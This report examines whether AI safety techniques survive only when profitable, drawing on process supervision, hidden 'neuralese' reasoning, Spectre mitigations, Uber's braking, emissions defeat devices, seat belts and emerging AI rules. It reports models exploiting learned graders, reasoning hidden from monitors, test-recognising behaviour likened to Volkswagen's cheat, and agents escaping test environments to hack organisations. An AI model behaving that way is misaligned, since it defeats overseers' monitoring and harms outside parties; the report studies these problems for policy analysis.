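A developer, a customer or a product's owner sometimes removes a safety feature entirely because the product works better or costs less without it. This goes further than training against the best detector, which leaves the detector in place even if it no longer works. Such removals are the most direct evidence that safety techniques must be profitable to survive competition, although some of the best-known examples support this claim less than they seem to.

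### Rewarding each step of the reasoning

A developer can train a language model to solve mathematics problems by grading only its final answers, which is called outcome supervision, or by grading every step of its written work, which is called process supervision. Under outcome supervision, a model can get full marks for an answer it reached through bad reasoning or an unintended trick. Many safety researchers preferred process supervision because it rewards reasoning that people have checked and approved.

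*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods at OpenAI. Human labellers marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, stopping at the first mistake in each. A second model, the grader, learned to predict their marks. It scored a whole solution by multiplying its estimates of the probability that each step was correct. Ten steps rated 98% each give a score of 82%, but if one of the ten is rated 20% instead, the score falls to 17%.

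A single fixed model then wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and the grader picked the one it rated highest. Its picks were correct 78.2% of the time, compared with about 72% for a grader trained only on final answers. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the first grader scored 72.9% and the second 63.8%. The two graders had been trained on different sets of solutions, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller models and identical solutions, and process supervision again did better.

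OpenAI reported in *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) that process supervision had a negative alignment tax, "at least in the math domain", and hoped this would encourage developers to adopt it. But the experiments measured only how often the chosen answers were right. A commenter on LessWrong's copy pointed out that the safety benefit rested on an analogy. A 2022 study by Uesato and others had provided some evidence for that benefit, finding that process supervision made models less likely to reach right answers through wrong reasoning.

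The experiments also never used the grader to train the model that wrote the solutions, so that model had no chance to learn what fools the grader.

### Why DeepSeek rewarded final answers

DeepSeek tried step-by-step grading in training, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists three problems with it. A single step is hard to define in general reasoning. It is also hard to judge whether a step is right, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Finally, when the grader is a model, the model in training learns to exploit the grader's mistakes, so the developer has to keep retraining the grader.

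DeepSeek instead used simple programs to check answers, by comparing a number with the known solution or running code against test cases, and rewarded the correct ones. This raised the score of its experimental model R1-Zero on a difficult mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. Training took 10,400 steps with 512 solutions in each, or about 5.3 million in total. That is about 70 times as many as OpenAI's labellers had marked, and a single solution could be tens of thousands of tokens long.

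DeepSeek's and OpenAI's findings are compatible. OpenAI had tested process graders on ranking finished answers, and DeepSeek agreed that they do this well. But DeepSeek found that in large-scale training, their advantages were limited compared with the extra computing they needed. The same technique can therefore have a negative tax when used to rank answers and a positive tax when used in training.

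This is also a weak example of removal. DeepSeek tried process supervision early in development and left it out, so the case shows how a safety technique can fail to get into a product, not how a product loses one. DeepSeek published no figures for the failed attempt and warned that the failure didn't prove the approach unworkable. Its objection was to graders that a model can fool, and it avoided learned graders of *final* answers on reasoning tasks for the same reason.

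Elsewhere, DeepSeek accepted slightly worse performance to make its model's reasoning easier to read, which people prefer. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so for R1 the company added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. Users could see the benefit of that change, but few would notice whether training had rewarded each reasoning step separately.

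### Process supervision without the people

*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that outcome rewards are still the usual choice for training models to reason. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that they are easy to compute when a program can check the answer, and *VeriGate* (2026) adds that they are hard to exploit if the checker is trustworthy. But a solution with nine good steps and one error gets the same zero as nonsense, so researchers keep looking for ways to add step-level rewards that are not too hard to compute or too easy to exploit.

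*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) reports that labelling costs remain a central problem. One solution is to train without step labels. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) have a grader write out its checks of each step and then predict whether the final answer is right. Only the prediction earns a reward, but careful checking makes the prediction more accurate, so the checking improves too. A small model with 4 billion parameters did well after training on just 3,200 solutions. Ordinary training may also produce this ability as a by-product. *Is PRM Necessary?* (2025) found that R1 and a similar model judged steps better than models trained specifically for that task.

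Step-level rewards can also go wrong in AI agents. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that an agent rewarded for each field it fills in on a web form may keep filling in fields and never submit the form. It recommends rewarding only progress that a program can verify. Rewards for efficiency should depend on reaching the goal, but safety rewards should apply even when the agent fails.

Process supervision has partly come back, mainly because it can improve performance. But OpenAI's safety argument depended on people approving the reasoning, so the human labels were the main reason to think the original method was safer, and they were also its most expensive part. A grader that learns only from outcomes will give high scores to whatever steps tend to come before a right answer, whether or not a person would approve of them.

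### Reasoning that people can read

A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can work out in one pass. To solve a harder problem, it writes down an intermediate result and reads it back in. Developers adopted written reasoning because it made models much more capable, but it also lets people see some of what a model is doing. OpenAI reported in 2025 that reading a model's reasoning had helped it catch misbehaviour during training, according to Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*

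Text carries much less information than the model's internal state, though. At the end of each pass, the model turns a long list of numbers into a probability for every possible next token, as *Reflections on Neuralese* describes. It then picks one token, and only that token goes back in at the first layer. With 131,072 possible tokens, one token can carry at most 17 bits of information. A list of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, can hold 65,536 bits, almost 4,000 times as much. A model couldn't use all of that capacity, but even a small part of it would be a large gain.

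Researchers call reasoning in internal numbers "latent reasoning" or "neuralese". It could also let a model keep several possible solutions open at once, while written reasoning usually commits to one, according to Turing Post's *Latent reasoning AI thinking without words*. It might need fewer steps too, but it requires developers to use new training methods.

*Reinforcement learning scaling might incentivise hidden* argues that as developers do more reinforcement learning, they have less reason to avoid hidden reasoning. In pretraining, a model can process every word of a document at the same time because the whole text already exists. If each word depended on internal numbers from the word before, the model would have to process the document in order, and training would be much slower. In reinforcement learning, the model has to produce its answer one token at a time anyway.

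At least one leading developer appears to have taken a step in this direction. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved OpenAI's Astra model but would make less of its thinking visible. An anonymous source called the technique "recurrent depth", according to Hashim. A model that uses it does more computation internally before it writes anything, typically by running through the same layers more than once, which lets a smaller, cheaper model perform better.

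OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny this but said that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Suppose a problem needs 1,200 sequential layers of computation. A 60-layer model that runs through its layers once per token must write at least 20 tokens to solve it, while one that runs through them twice per token must write at least 10. A monitor then has half as much to read, but the model still can't solve the whole problem without writing intermediate tokens. A model reasoning fully in neuralese might write nothing until the answer.

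Astra is therefore at most a case of partial removal. Pachocki's figure is reassuring because GPT-4 could do little in a single pass. But it describes how much reasoning a model *could* leave unwritten and doesn't show how well monitors work on Astra. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought that if the report was true, the change might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Other critics worried about the precedent because they don't want any developer to give up any readability for performance.

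The danger that readable reasoning guards against still existed. Chivers (2026), in *OpenAI's new Astra model has private thoughts*, noted that the news followed the Hugging Face breach, which many people had argued OpenAI could have stopped sooner by monitoring its models' reasoning better.

Outsiders learned about Astra's design from a leak. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a measure of the longest chain of computation a model can carry out without writing anything down. Redwood wants companies to disclose how much hidden reasoning their designs allow, which would let outsiders track such changes from one model to the next.

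### Protection that had become redundant

Some safety features become less necessary with time. In 2018 researchers published Spectre and related attacks on a shortcut that modern processors use to save time. A processor predicts which instructions will come next and runs them early. It discards the results when a prediction is wrong, but the discarded work leaves traces that a malicious program can measure to work out secrets such as passwords. The fixes made computers noticeably slower.

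In 2025 Intel and Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, agreed to turn off one set of these protections in the Compute Runtime, software that lets programs use Intel's graphics chips for general calculations. Turning them off made some work up to 20% faster. Canonical's public change log shows the change in proposed updates for Ubuntu 24.04 that July (McKee, 2025).

The companies publicly justified the change by saying that the kernel, the core of the operating system, already protected against Spectre, and that the software would warn anyone running a modified kernel without that protection. According to the proposal, as quoted by Fudzilla, both companies' security teams had approved the change and there were no known attacks. Wccftech's *Ubuntu To Disable Intel GPU Security Mitigations To Improve Graphics Performance* reports that Intel's own published version of the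 software already had the protections turned off.

In Schneier on Security's *Ubuntu Disables Spectre/Meltdown Protections* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier agreed with Ubuntu's decision because such attacks are difficult and criminals have much easier ones. Some readers objected that nobody knows which attacks researchers will discover next. Another reader kept the protections on a home laptop used for browsing but turned them off on powerful machines that never went online, which made those machines up to 30% faster.

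This is the most defensible of these removals. The companies removed the feature to improve performance, but another safeguard covered the same threat, and they explained the change where critics could challenge it. A rule against ever removing a safety feature would have kept one that reduced performance considerably while adding little protection.

### Uber's emergency braking

Uber also turned off one safeguard and relied on a much weaker one. In March 2018, one of its self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its own system was driving.

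Performance was not the main reason for that decision. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, reported in 2019 that Volvo's radar and Uber's used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other. The brakes also had no way to prioritize commands from two systems.

A second decision is a clearer example of limiting a safety feature to improve performance. When Uber's own software detected an emergency, it waited one second before braking, because Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard. The company relied on a human operator to step in, but the operator was looking at a phone. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its own system switched on. The car avoided the collision in 17 and slowed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

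After the fatal crash, Uber suspended its road tests for about nine months. By the time it resumed them, it had removed the one-second delay and made Volvo's braking work alongside its own system, which it could have done before the crash.

### Diesel engines and the people who own them

From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that cut back their pollution controls on the road, and it hid this with software that recognised the conditions of an official emissions test. The controls ran fully during the test, but on the road the cars could emit up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. About 590,000 US cars, including some Audis and Porsches, had such software.

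When Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017, it admitted that its staff had realised they could not design a diesel engine that met the American emissions limit and also attracted enough customers. Running the emissions controls fully would have used more fuel, worn out parts sooner or made drivers refill a tank of cleaning fluid more often. By limiting them, Volkswagen could sell a car that was cheap to run and appeared to be clean.

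Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars with portable instruments. Volkswagen paid $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties, on top of a settlement worth up to $14.7 billion. Under the survival condition, a penalty that large should easily have kept the controls running, but the chance of getting caught seemed small because the cars always passed the official test. A rule that applied to every carmaker didn't help, because regulators checked compliance only in the laboratory. An AI model that recognises tests poses the same problem, even if no engineer programs it to cheat.

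In 2020 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that owners had disabled the pollution controls on more than 550,000 diesel pickup trucks over about a decade. The agency compared the extra pollution to adding 9 million legal trucks to the roads, or about 16 for each altered truck. Owners gained power and fuel economy and avoided expensive repairs, but exposed people nearby to more pollution.

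The alterations were illegal, but inspecting half a million trucks is much harder than inspecting a few manufacturers. From 2020 to 2023, the agency made stopping devices that defeat pollution controls a national enforcement priority, and focused on the companies that made and sold them.

Like the truck owners, people who run AI models with published weights can go without safety features. DeepSeek's own service checks R1's conversations for sensitive keywords and sends any matches to another model for review. In the company's test of 1,120 questions, this filter cut unsafe answers from 25.2% to 8.5% but raised the refusal rate from 5.6% to 27.3%. The filter is not part of the weights. DeepSeek recommends that anyone offering R1 as a service build a similar one, but it can't see who does, and a company that doesn't will save money and have fewer frustrated customers.

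### What makes removal likely

| Feature | Who removed or weakened it | Could outsiders tell? | Had the danger fallen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process supervision | Developer, before release | Yes, DeepSeek published its reasons | No |
| Readable reasoning in Astra (in part) | Developer | Only from a leak | No |
| Spectre protections for graphics chips | Suppliers | Yes, from public records | Mostly, because the kernel covered it |
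| Emergency braking in Uber's test cars | Business customer of Volvo | Not before the crash | No |
| Volkswagen's pollution controls | Manufacturer | Not until road tests | No |
| Pollution controls on diesel trucks | Owners | Rarely, for any one truck | No |

In most of these cases, the person who could remove the feature regularly dealt with its drawbacks but bore little of the harm it prevented. Truck owners paid for every repair and breathed little of the extra smoke. Uber's engineers would have dealt with false alarms on every test drive, while fatal accidents were rare. AI developers have a similar incentive to remove misuse filters, though Anthropic has less reason to remove its own because it has made them cheaper to run.

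How easily someone can remove the feature also matters. A user can leave out a separate filter without touching the model, but can't make a finished model reason in neuralese instead of readable text. A developer can, but only by redesigning the model. Users therefore can't easily remove features built into a product, but the developer can still drop them after finding a better design.

Competition explains only some of these removals. Volkswagen wanted to sell more cars, and OpenAI presumably wants a model that is cheaper and more capable than its rivals'. But a man who removes the pollution controls from his own truck is not competing in a market, and Uber would have had a conflict between two radars even without competitors. Users would still have a reason to remove a safety feature even if a common rule took away every competitive reason to drop it.

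Companies are more likely to remove a safety feature they should have kept if they can do it in secret. Intel and Canonical had to defend their decision to security experts, whereas Volkswagen's decision stood for years because nobody outside the company could see it. Disclosure wouldn't prevent every removal, since DeepSeek openly explained why it had dropped process supervision and faced no penalty. But disclosure lets customers and regulators ask whether the threat has fallen.

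These cases can't show how often safety features are removed, because features that stay in place seldom make the news and some removals remain secret. The list may therefore make removal look more or less common than it is. Only the diesel truck case has a usable total. About 15% of the trucks built with pollution controls were altered, so owners apparently left the controls alone on roughly 85%, even though removing them would have made many of those trucks more powerful. The 15% estimate came from enforcement investigations, which may have missed some tampering. Nobody has counted how many safety features AI developers have introduced and how many they have later dropped.

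## Safety measures that lasted without paying for themselves

American pollution controls lasted for decades, even though the Clean Air Act made the factories it covered less productive. This is evidence against the claim that only profitable safety techniques can survive competition.

### A cheap rule that still cost money

The United States limited sulphur dioxide, a gas from coal-fired power stations that causes acid rain, in a way that greatly reduced the cost of compliance without eliminating it. Under a 1990 law, the government capped national emissions and gave each power station permits, each good for one ton. Stations that emitted less than their permits allowed could sell the spare ones, and those that emitted more had to buy some.

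Suppose two power stations are each one permit short. Cutting a ton of emissions costs the first $100 and the second $600, so they would spend $700 if they acted separately. If the first cuts two tons and sells its spare permit to the second for $300, the cuts cost only $200 in total. A case study of the first station alone would show a $100 profit, but the law still leaves the two stations $200 poorer overall.

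Power stations' sulphur dioxide emissions fell by 36% between 1990 and 2004, while they generated 25% more electricity from coal. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) puts the annual cost of the cuts at $0.5 billion to $2 billion, well below the forecasts and at least 15% less than prescriptive rules would have cost. Innovation explains part of the saving, as the weak and narrow versions of the Porter hypothesis predict. Another large part was luck, because Congress had deregulated railway freight years earlier, which made it much cheaper to bring low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana to power stations in the East.

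Power stations complied almost perfectly despite the remaining cost. They faced a fine of $2,000 for every ton they emitted without a permit, and instruments measured their emissions continuously. If the programme caused the whole reduction between 1990 and 2004, the average cut cost roughly $90 to $350 a ton, far less than the fine. The public gained between $59 billion and $116 billion a year, mostly through better health, but none of that was income for the power stations.

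The case has two weaknesses as a guide to AI. In 1990, regulators set electric utilities' prices according to the utilities' costs, so utilities had less to fear from competition than AI developers do. The permit market also depended entirely on government, and it virtually collapsed after court decisions and further regulation.

### What the law did for seat belts

Carmakers compete much harder than utilities did. According to *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026), Ford ran a safety campaign in 1956 that offered seat belts for an extra $9, but gained no advantage over its rivals. Henry Ford II reportedly complained that Chevrolet was selling cars in the meantime. Volvo made the three-point belt standard in 1959, let other carmakers use the design, and went on to become one of the best-known names in the industry. Arbel credits Volvo's bet on safety for this, though nobody can say how many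 cars the belt itself sold.

Volvo's success supports the sufficiency claim only for a company in Volvo's position. A carmaker can attract cautious buyers by being safer than its competitors, but it loses that advantage if they all fit the same belt. Most carmakers therefore had little reason to follow Volvo, even though the design was free to use. Nine years after Volvo's decision, the United States required belts in new cars. Carmakers then had to fit belts whether or not they helped sell cars, and none could undercut another by leaving them out.

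In the early 1980s only about one American in seven wore a seat belt, even though cars came with them. New York passed the first state law requiring people to wear belts in 1984, most other states followed, and by 2010 about 85% of people in front seats were wearing them. Publicity and policing helped too. AI may also need rules requiring developers to supply safeguards and rules requiring the businesses that run the models to use them, because a business can leave out a safeguard that the developer supplied, as with DeepSeek's filter.

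### Why a weak rule can make products less safe

A rule that binds every competitor can still fail if it applies to the wrong companies. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a provider that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it for one use, such as medical screening. The provider brings the model to a safety level *x*, and the specialist then raises it to *y*. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue as they agreed beforehand. In the simplest version, with an equal split, their profits are

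$$\text{provider: } \frac{y}{2} - x^2 \qquad\qquad \text{specialist: } \frac{y}{2} - (y-x)^2$$

The squared terms make each further improvement cost more than the last. Without any rule, each company stops after adding 0.25, because more safety would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue, so the product ends up at 0.5.

Now suppose a regulator requires the finished product to reach a safety level of 0.49, which it already exceeds, and puts no requirement on the provider. The provider now knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 even when starting from zero. The provider therefore stops spending on safety and still collects half of the revenue, while the specialist does all the safety work for almost no profit.

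| Rule | Provider adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Provider's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Finished product must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Provider must reach 0.5 and finished product 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 on the finished product alone pulls safety down to that minimum, so the worst choice costs a quarter of the original safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule has this effect however the two companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share. (In Tsoy's model, a standard that firms already meet changes nothing.)

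In the last row, the regulator sets a standard for both companies. Safety doubles and both profits rise by a third. The companies could not achieve this with a private promise. Once the provider had reached 0.5, the specialist would earn more by stopping at 0.75. It would make 0.313 and leave the provider with 0.125, less than the provider made with no agreement. The provider can foresee this, so it would not do the extra work. A legal standard lets each company rely on the other, and both would be willing to pay something for it.

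Laufer and colleagues also let the companies invest in performance. In their abstract, they claim gains in both performance and safety, but in their main illustration, with one provider and three specialists, standards on both levels make the products safer and leave performance unchanged. Both companies go beyond the legal minimum if work on safety makes work on performance cheaper, but if it makes performance more expensive, they invest less in performance the more it raises that cost.

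Profits can rise in this model because customers pay for safety. A standard on both levels could also preserve a safeguard that mainly protects people who aren't customers, but the companies would bear a net cost.

### The AI rules now in force

The European Union regulates the provider directly. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models by fining companies up to 3% of their yearly sales. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission can also inspect models and restrict their access to the European market.

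For a developer with sales of $50 billion, the largest fine would be $1.5 billion. If the developer thinks it has a one in five chance of paying that in a given year, *p* is $300 million. That is more than enough to protect a misuse filter that costs a few million. It might not protect a technique like OpenAI's new monitoring, which adds about 20% to computing costs, or $2 billion a year on a computing bill of $10 billion. That is more than the maximum fine. Losing the European market would cost more than either the fine or the monitoring, so the power to restrict access may matter most for expensive techniques.

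The first cases will test how far these powers reach. After agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations in the summer of 2026, the Commission asked both companies for details. It may open formal investigations in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). But the AI Act exempts research, and legal experts doubt that it covers incidents during tests. If they are right, the expected fine for lacking safeguards inside the laboratory, where these agents escaped, is close to zero.

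In the United States, an executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

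Losing its best products for almost three weeks is a serious penalty for any developer, but a penalty helps a safety technique survive only if using the technique makes the penalty less likely. The government has not explained which safeguards would satisfy it, and in November The Information reported that the government was refusing to release information about the framework. A developer might respond by investing in safety or in better relations with the White House.

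The White House accord of September 2026 sets no penalty for breaking it. Leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, promised to set up internal controls, hire external auditors and have a board committee review the results. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. They added that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to.

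In December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The controls address a real danger, since they should keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. But the standards are internal, so a company can set low ones and meet them cheaply.

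Meyers and de Streel (2026), in *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation*, warn that very weak rules can add to firms' costs without changing what they do. Amazon and Microsoft supported their project, but the warning applies equally to rules that technology companies like. The accord could still gain some force. It mentions turning the steps into law later, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, which might include a company that advertised an audit and ignored the results. For now, the EU's fines are the only penalty these arrangements set in advance for breaking a written rule.

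### Costs that developers accepted

Developers have also given up performance, time and sales when no law clearly required it. Moonshot reported that removing cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. It later published the model's weights, so it cannot control how other people run the model. Removing the material from the training data is one of the few safeguards that users can't simply switch off in such a model, although they could train the missing skills back in.

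Anthropic's delay in pretraining its next model had a small direct effect on safety. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay of at least six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research during the delay. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, which may cost it more than the delay because it can't sell those models widely in the meantime.

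OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September 2026, the day before a White House meeting. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay may have been a smaller sacrifice than it sounds, because the company was reportedly raising at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

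Reputation probably explains much of OpenAI's caution. Basu cites a New York Times report that insiders had warned of safety problems months before the first break-ins, and that executives had dismissed them. The company became visibly more careful after the breaches were public. By then, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll cited in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Such opinions also make strict laws more likely, so a company may hold back a model partly to persuade politicians that it can regulate itself.

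Neither motive fits Anthropic quite as well. Its delay did not follow an incident, and it asked for more regulation in the same announcement, which a company that only wanted to avoid regulation would be unlikely to do. But it may expect to cope with regulation better than its rivals, and its reputation for caution attracts staff and customers. Moonshot was not party to the American accord, and its stated aim was to limit misuse. It may also have wanted to avoid blame if someone used its model for a major cyberattack.

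These decisions are exceptions to the claim that developers drop whatever loses money, and the developers' values may partly explain them. But the decisions are recent, and each was affordable. Moonshot kept most of its model's hacking ability, and OpenAI and Anthropic could raise enormous sums from investors. A better test would be a developer that kept an expensive safeguard for several years while losing customers to a rival without one.

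### Commitments that developers loosened

Promises about the future have held up less well. In 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of superintelligent AI. According to Arbel, the team got only 1% to 2%. OpenAI gave up nothing when it made the promise, but keeping it would have meant taking processors away from products and new models every week.

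OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company tests for severe risks and what safeguards it will apply. A revision in April 2025 allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Even so, a less careful competitor can now influence how careful OpenAI's own policy requires it to be.

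Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. In May 2025, shortly before first applying a stricter security level, the company narrowed that level so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. A new version of the policy in February 2026 dropped the promise to unilaterally stop training more capable models if the company could not make them safe enough. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace of development and the world might be less safe.

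That argument is close to the necessity claim, and it comes from a company that has often accepted costs for safety. In Gan's model of a race between three labs, one lab's restraint reduced the chance of catastrophe by about a quarter as much as a common rule would. This supports the argument in part, but the reduction is still large. Nine months after dropping its promise, Anthropic delayed a model anyway. It seems to have wanted to decide for itself when to stop, but outsiders can rely on such decisions much less than on a promise.

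A promise is more likely to last if breaking it is expensive. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, model pairs of developers racing for a prize. A developer that ignores precautions moves faster but may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained. If carelessness makes it 1.5 times as fast, the outcome depends on the risk of disaster:

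| Risk of disaster | Better for the developers as a group | What competition produces |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Taking risks | Taking risks |
| 33% to 78% | Taking precautions | Taking risks |
| Above 78% | Taking precautions | Taking precautions |

Punishing every careless developer helps in the middle row but slows useful work in the top row, and a regulator may not know which row applies. Han and colleagues instead let developers choose whether to sign a safety agreement. The other developer or an outside institution punishes only those who sign and then break it, by slowing them down. Developers who want precautions can then agree to take them together, and those who sign and cheat gain less. This approach produced good outcomes at every level of risk.

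"Good" here means good for the developers' own earnings. A disaster in the model destroys the careless developer's winnings and hurts nobody else, so the top row would shrink if the public's losses counted. The mechanism still helps in judging the White House accord, which has the voluntary signatures but no punishment for breaking the agreement. The auditors could supply the missing evidence of cheating if they published their findings, and a government could then refuse contracts to a company that had broken the agreement.

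### Making safety pay through policy

Critics of the accord told Rugaber and colleagues that companies should be legally liable for the harm they cause. Liability adds to *p* without an inspector having to find the fault first. It works best when a victim can prove both the loss and its cause, as a hospital might after a break-in by an AI agent. It is least effective for the largest harms, because a company worth $1 trillion that causes $10 trillion of damage can pay for at most a tenth of it, and so has far too little reason to be careful.

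Compulsory insurance can turn a rare loss into a regular expense. If a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $20 billion accident, an insurer has to charge at least $20 million a year. If a monitoring system halves the risk and the insurer can confirm this, the premium falls by $10 million, twice the system's shortfall in the earlier example. But insurers have no records of AI disasters comparable to the millions of car accidents they use to set car premiums. If they can't tell a careful developer from a careless one, they will charge both the same.

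Nuclear power has a partial solution, because American law gives each operator a financial stake in its rivals' safety. If an accident costs more than the damaged plant's insurance will cover, the operators of the other reactors have to contribute. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry created its own body to raise safety standards. Arbel cites this as a safety culture that came before regulation, but the operators already had a federal regulator and had to share the cost of major accidents.

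Arbel proposes "catalytic regulation", which would reward safety instead of punishing the lack of it, because American politicians are currently reluctant to impose mandates. One proposal is a tax credit for safety research. If the government refunds a share *t* of the cost, the survival condition becomes

$$b + d + p \ge (1 - t)\,c$$

The monitoring system in the earlier example costs $10 million and brings in $5 million, so a 50% credit would keep it running without any penalty. A misuse filter that brings in nothing would still lose money at any credit below 100%. Such a credit would make the filter cheaper for a developer that already wanted it, but would not persuade an indifferent developer to adopt it.

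Arbel's model is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which led companies to develop hundreds of drugs for rare diseases. The law also gave each drug seven years without direct competition. Patients or their insurers bought the drugs, but safety techniques that protect strangers have no such buyers.

A credit might also pay for work that developers would do anyway. Arbel recognises that safety research is hard to separate from capability research, and proposes audits, but thinks companies would have little reason to devise elaborate schemes for such modest sums. They might not need a scheme, because a developer that spends $500 million a year on RLHF could truthfully call much of it safety work and collect up to $100 million from a 20% credit without changing its work.

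Government contracts and tax credits for customers would add to *d* instead. Arbel suggests a tax credit of perhaps 10% for businesses that use AI services with a safety certificate. The credit would affect foreign developers too, as American efficiency standards for appliances affected foreign manufacturers. This could work well if the certificate tested the right things, because a 10% price advantage matters to API customers who switch easily. Government contracts would have a narrower effect, because a developer could build a safer version for the government and sell everyone else the cheaper one, unless the contract required the same safeguards in all its products.

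Rewarding safety with prestige costs the government least. Arbel cites a federal recognition programme whose member workplaces have injury rates about half their industries' averages. Much of that difference could arise because safer workplaces are more likely to apply and qualify. Many AI safety benchmarks mostly measure capability, so a developer could climb a public safety leaderboard by training a larger model, though Arbel thinks such a leaderboard would be hard to game.

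Arbel does not expect these rewards to replace mandates. They could pay for testing and early use of techniques that nobody yet knows enough about to require by law. Seat belts followed a similar path. Volvo's customers had been driving with the three-point belt for nine years when the United States made seat belts compulsory, so lawmakers knew that carmakers could build it and people could use it.
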